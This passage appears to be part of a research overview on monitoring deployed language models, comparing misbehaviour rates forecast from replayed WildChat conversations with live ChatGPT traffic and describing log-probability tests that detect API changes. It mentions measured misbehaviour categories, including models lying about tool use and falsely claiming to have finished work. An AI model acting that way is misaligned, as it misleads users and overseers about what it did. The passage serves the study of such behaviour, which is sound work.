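With very large samples, a two-sample test raises alarms over trivial differences. In an earlier version of their paper, Williams and colleagues report that a detector labelled 5.38% of about 300,000 real conversations as evaluations, and 5.12% of about 224,000 replayed ones. The difference is only about a quarter of a percentage point, but if the conversations are independent, chance would produce one this large less than once in 10,000 times.

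### WildChat as a substitute for live traffic

Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, so the team also tried the public WildChat dataset. They replayed 100,000 of its conversations through each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would have the lower rate 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

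In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the comparison to five models and 19 kinds of misbehaviour. The correlation between WildChat and live rates was 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11. They also ranked the five models on each kind of misbehaviour, and the rankings from WildChat and live traffic had an average correlation of 0.57.

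These results are surprisingly good for such old data. WildChat is two to three years older than the traffic it stood in for, and about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two messages from the user. Seegmiller and Preum found clear shifts within the 13 months WildChat covers, so a two-sample test between WildChat and 2026 ChatGPT traffic would almost certainly raise an alarm, even though many of the rates transferred to within a factor of three.

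Sheahan and Carroll marked six categories of misbehaviour that involve tools or long tasks, including lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished work, and found that errors in their rates were about 37 times larger than in the other categories. That figure must depend on the measure they used, because the average error for all misalignment categories was a factor of 3.6. Larger errors in these six categories are still to be expected, since WildChat contains few conversations in which a model uses tools.

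The same shift had little effect on some evaluation results and a large effect on others. A test on the prompts would have produced a single result for all 19 categories. To learn more from an alarm, an operator has to find out which requests have changed and which failures can occur in them. If the new traffic consists mainly of agent tasks, results about hateful language may still apply, while tool use needs to be evaluated again.

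### Variation within one deployment

Rates of misbehaviour also changed while the same model was in use. Williams and colleagues computed these rates for each week of the GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 deployments. The rate for the median category varied more within a deployment than from one model to the next, while the reverse was true for the categories that varied most.

An evaluation result from a single week can therefore be out of date a few weeks later, even without a new release. The cause may be a change in traffic, but OpenAI also updated its standing instructions and made other adjustments during these periods. A change in either traffic or instructions could raise an alarm in an activation test, and rerunning stored conversations with the old and new instructions would isolate the effect of the instructions. Williams and colleagues think replaying only the most recent conversations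 would have improved their forecasts, although they had chosen longer periods to cover seasonal changes.

Customers who use a model through a provider's interface may not know when it has changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a two-sample test for detecting such changes. It uses a permutation test to compare the log probabilities that the service assigns to the first token of its answer at different times. In experiments with deliberately altered models, the test detected changes as small as one step of fine-tuning. The researchers then monitored hundreds of live services and found dozens of unexplained changes.

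This two-sample test works on real deployed models, but it measures something different from the activation test. The customer chooses the prompts, so a change in the log probabilities can't come from users and suggests that the service has changed. A customer who wants to know whether an old evaluation still applies has to monitor both the service and user traffic, since either can change while the other stays the same.
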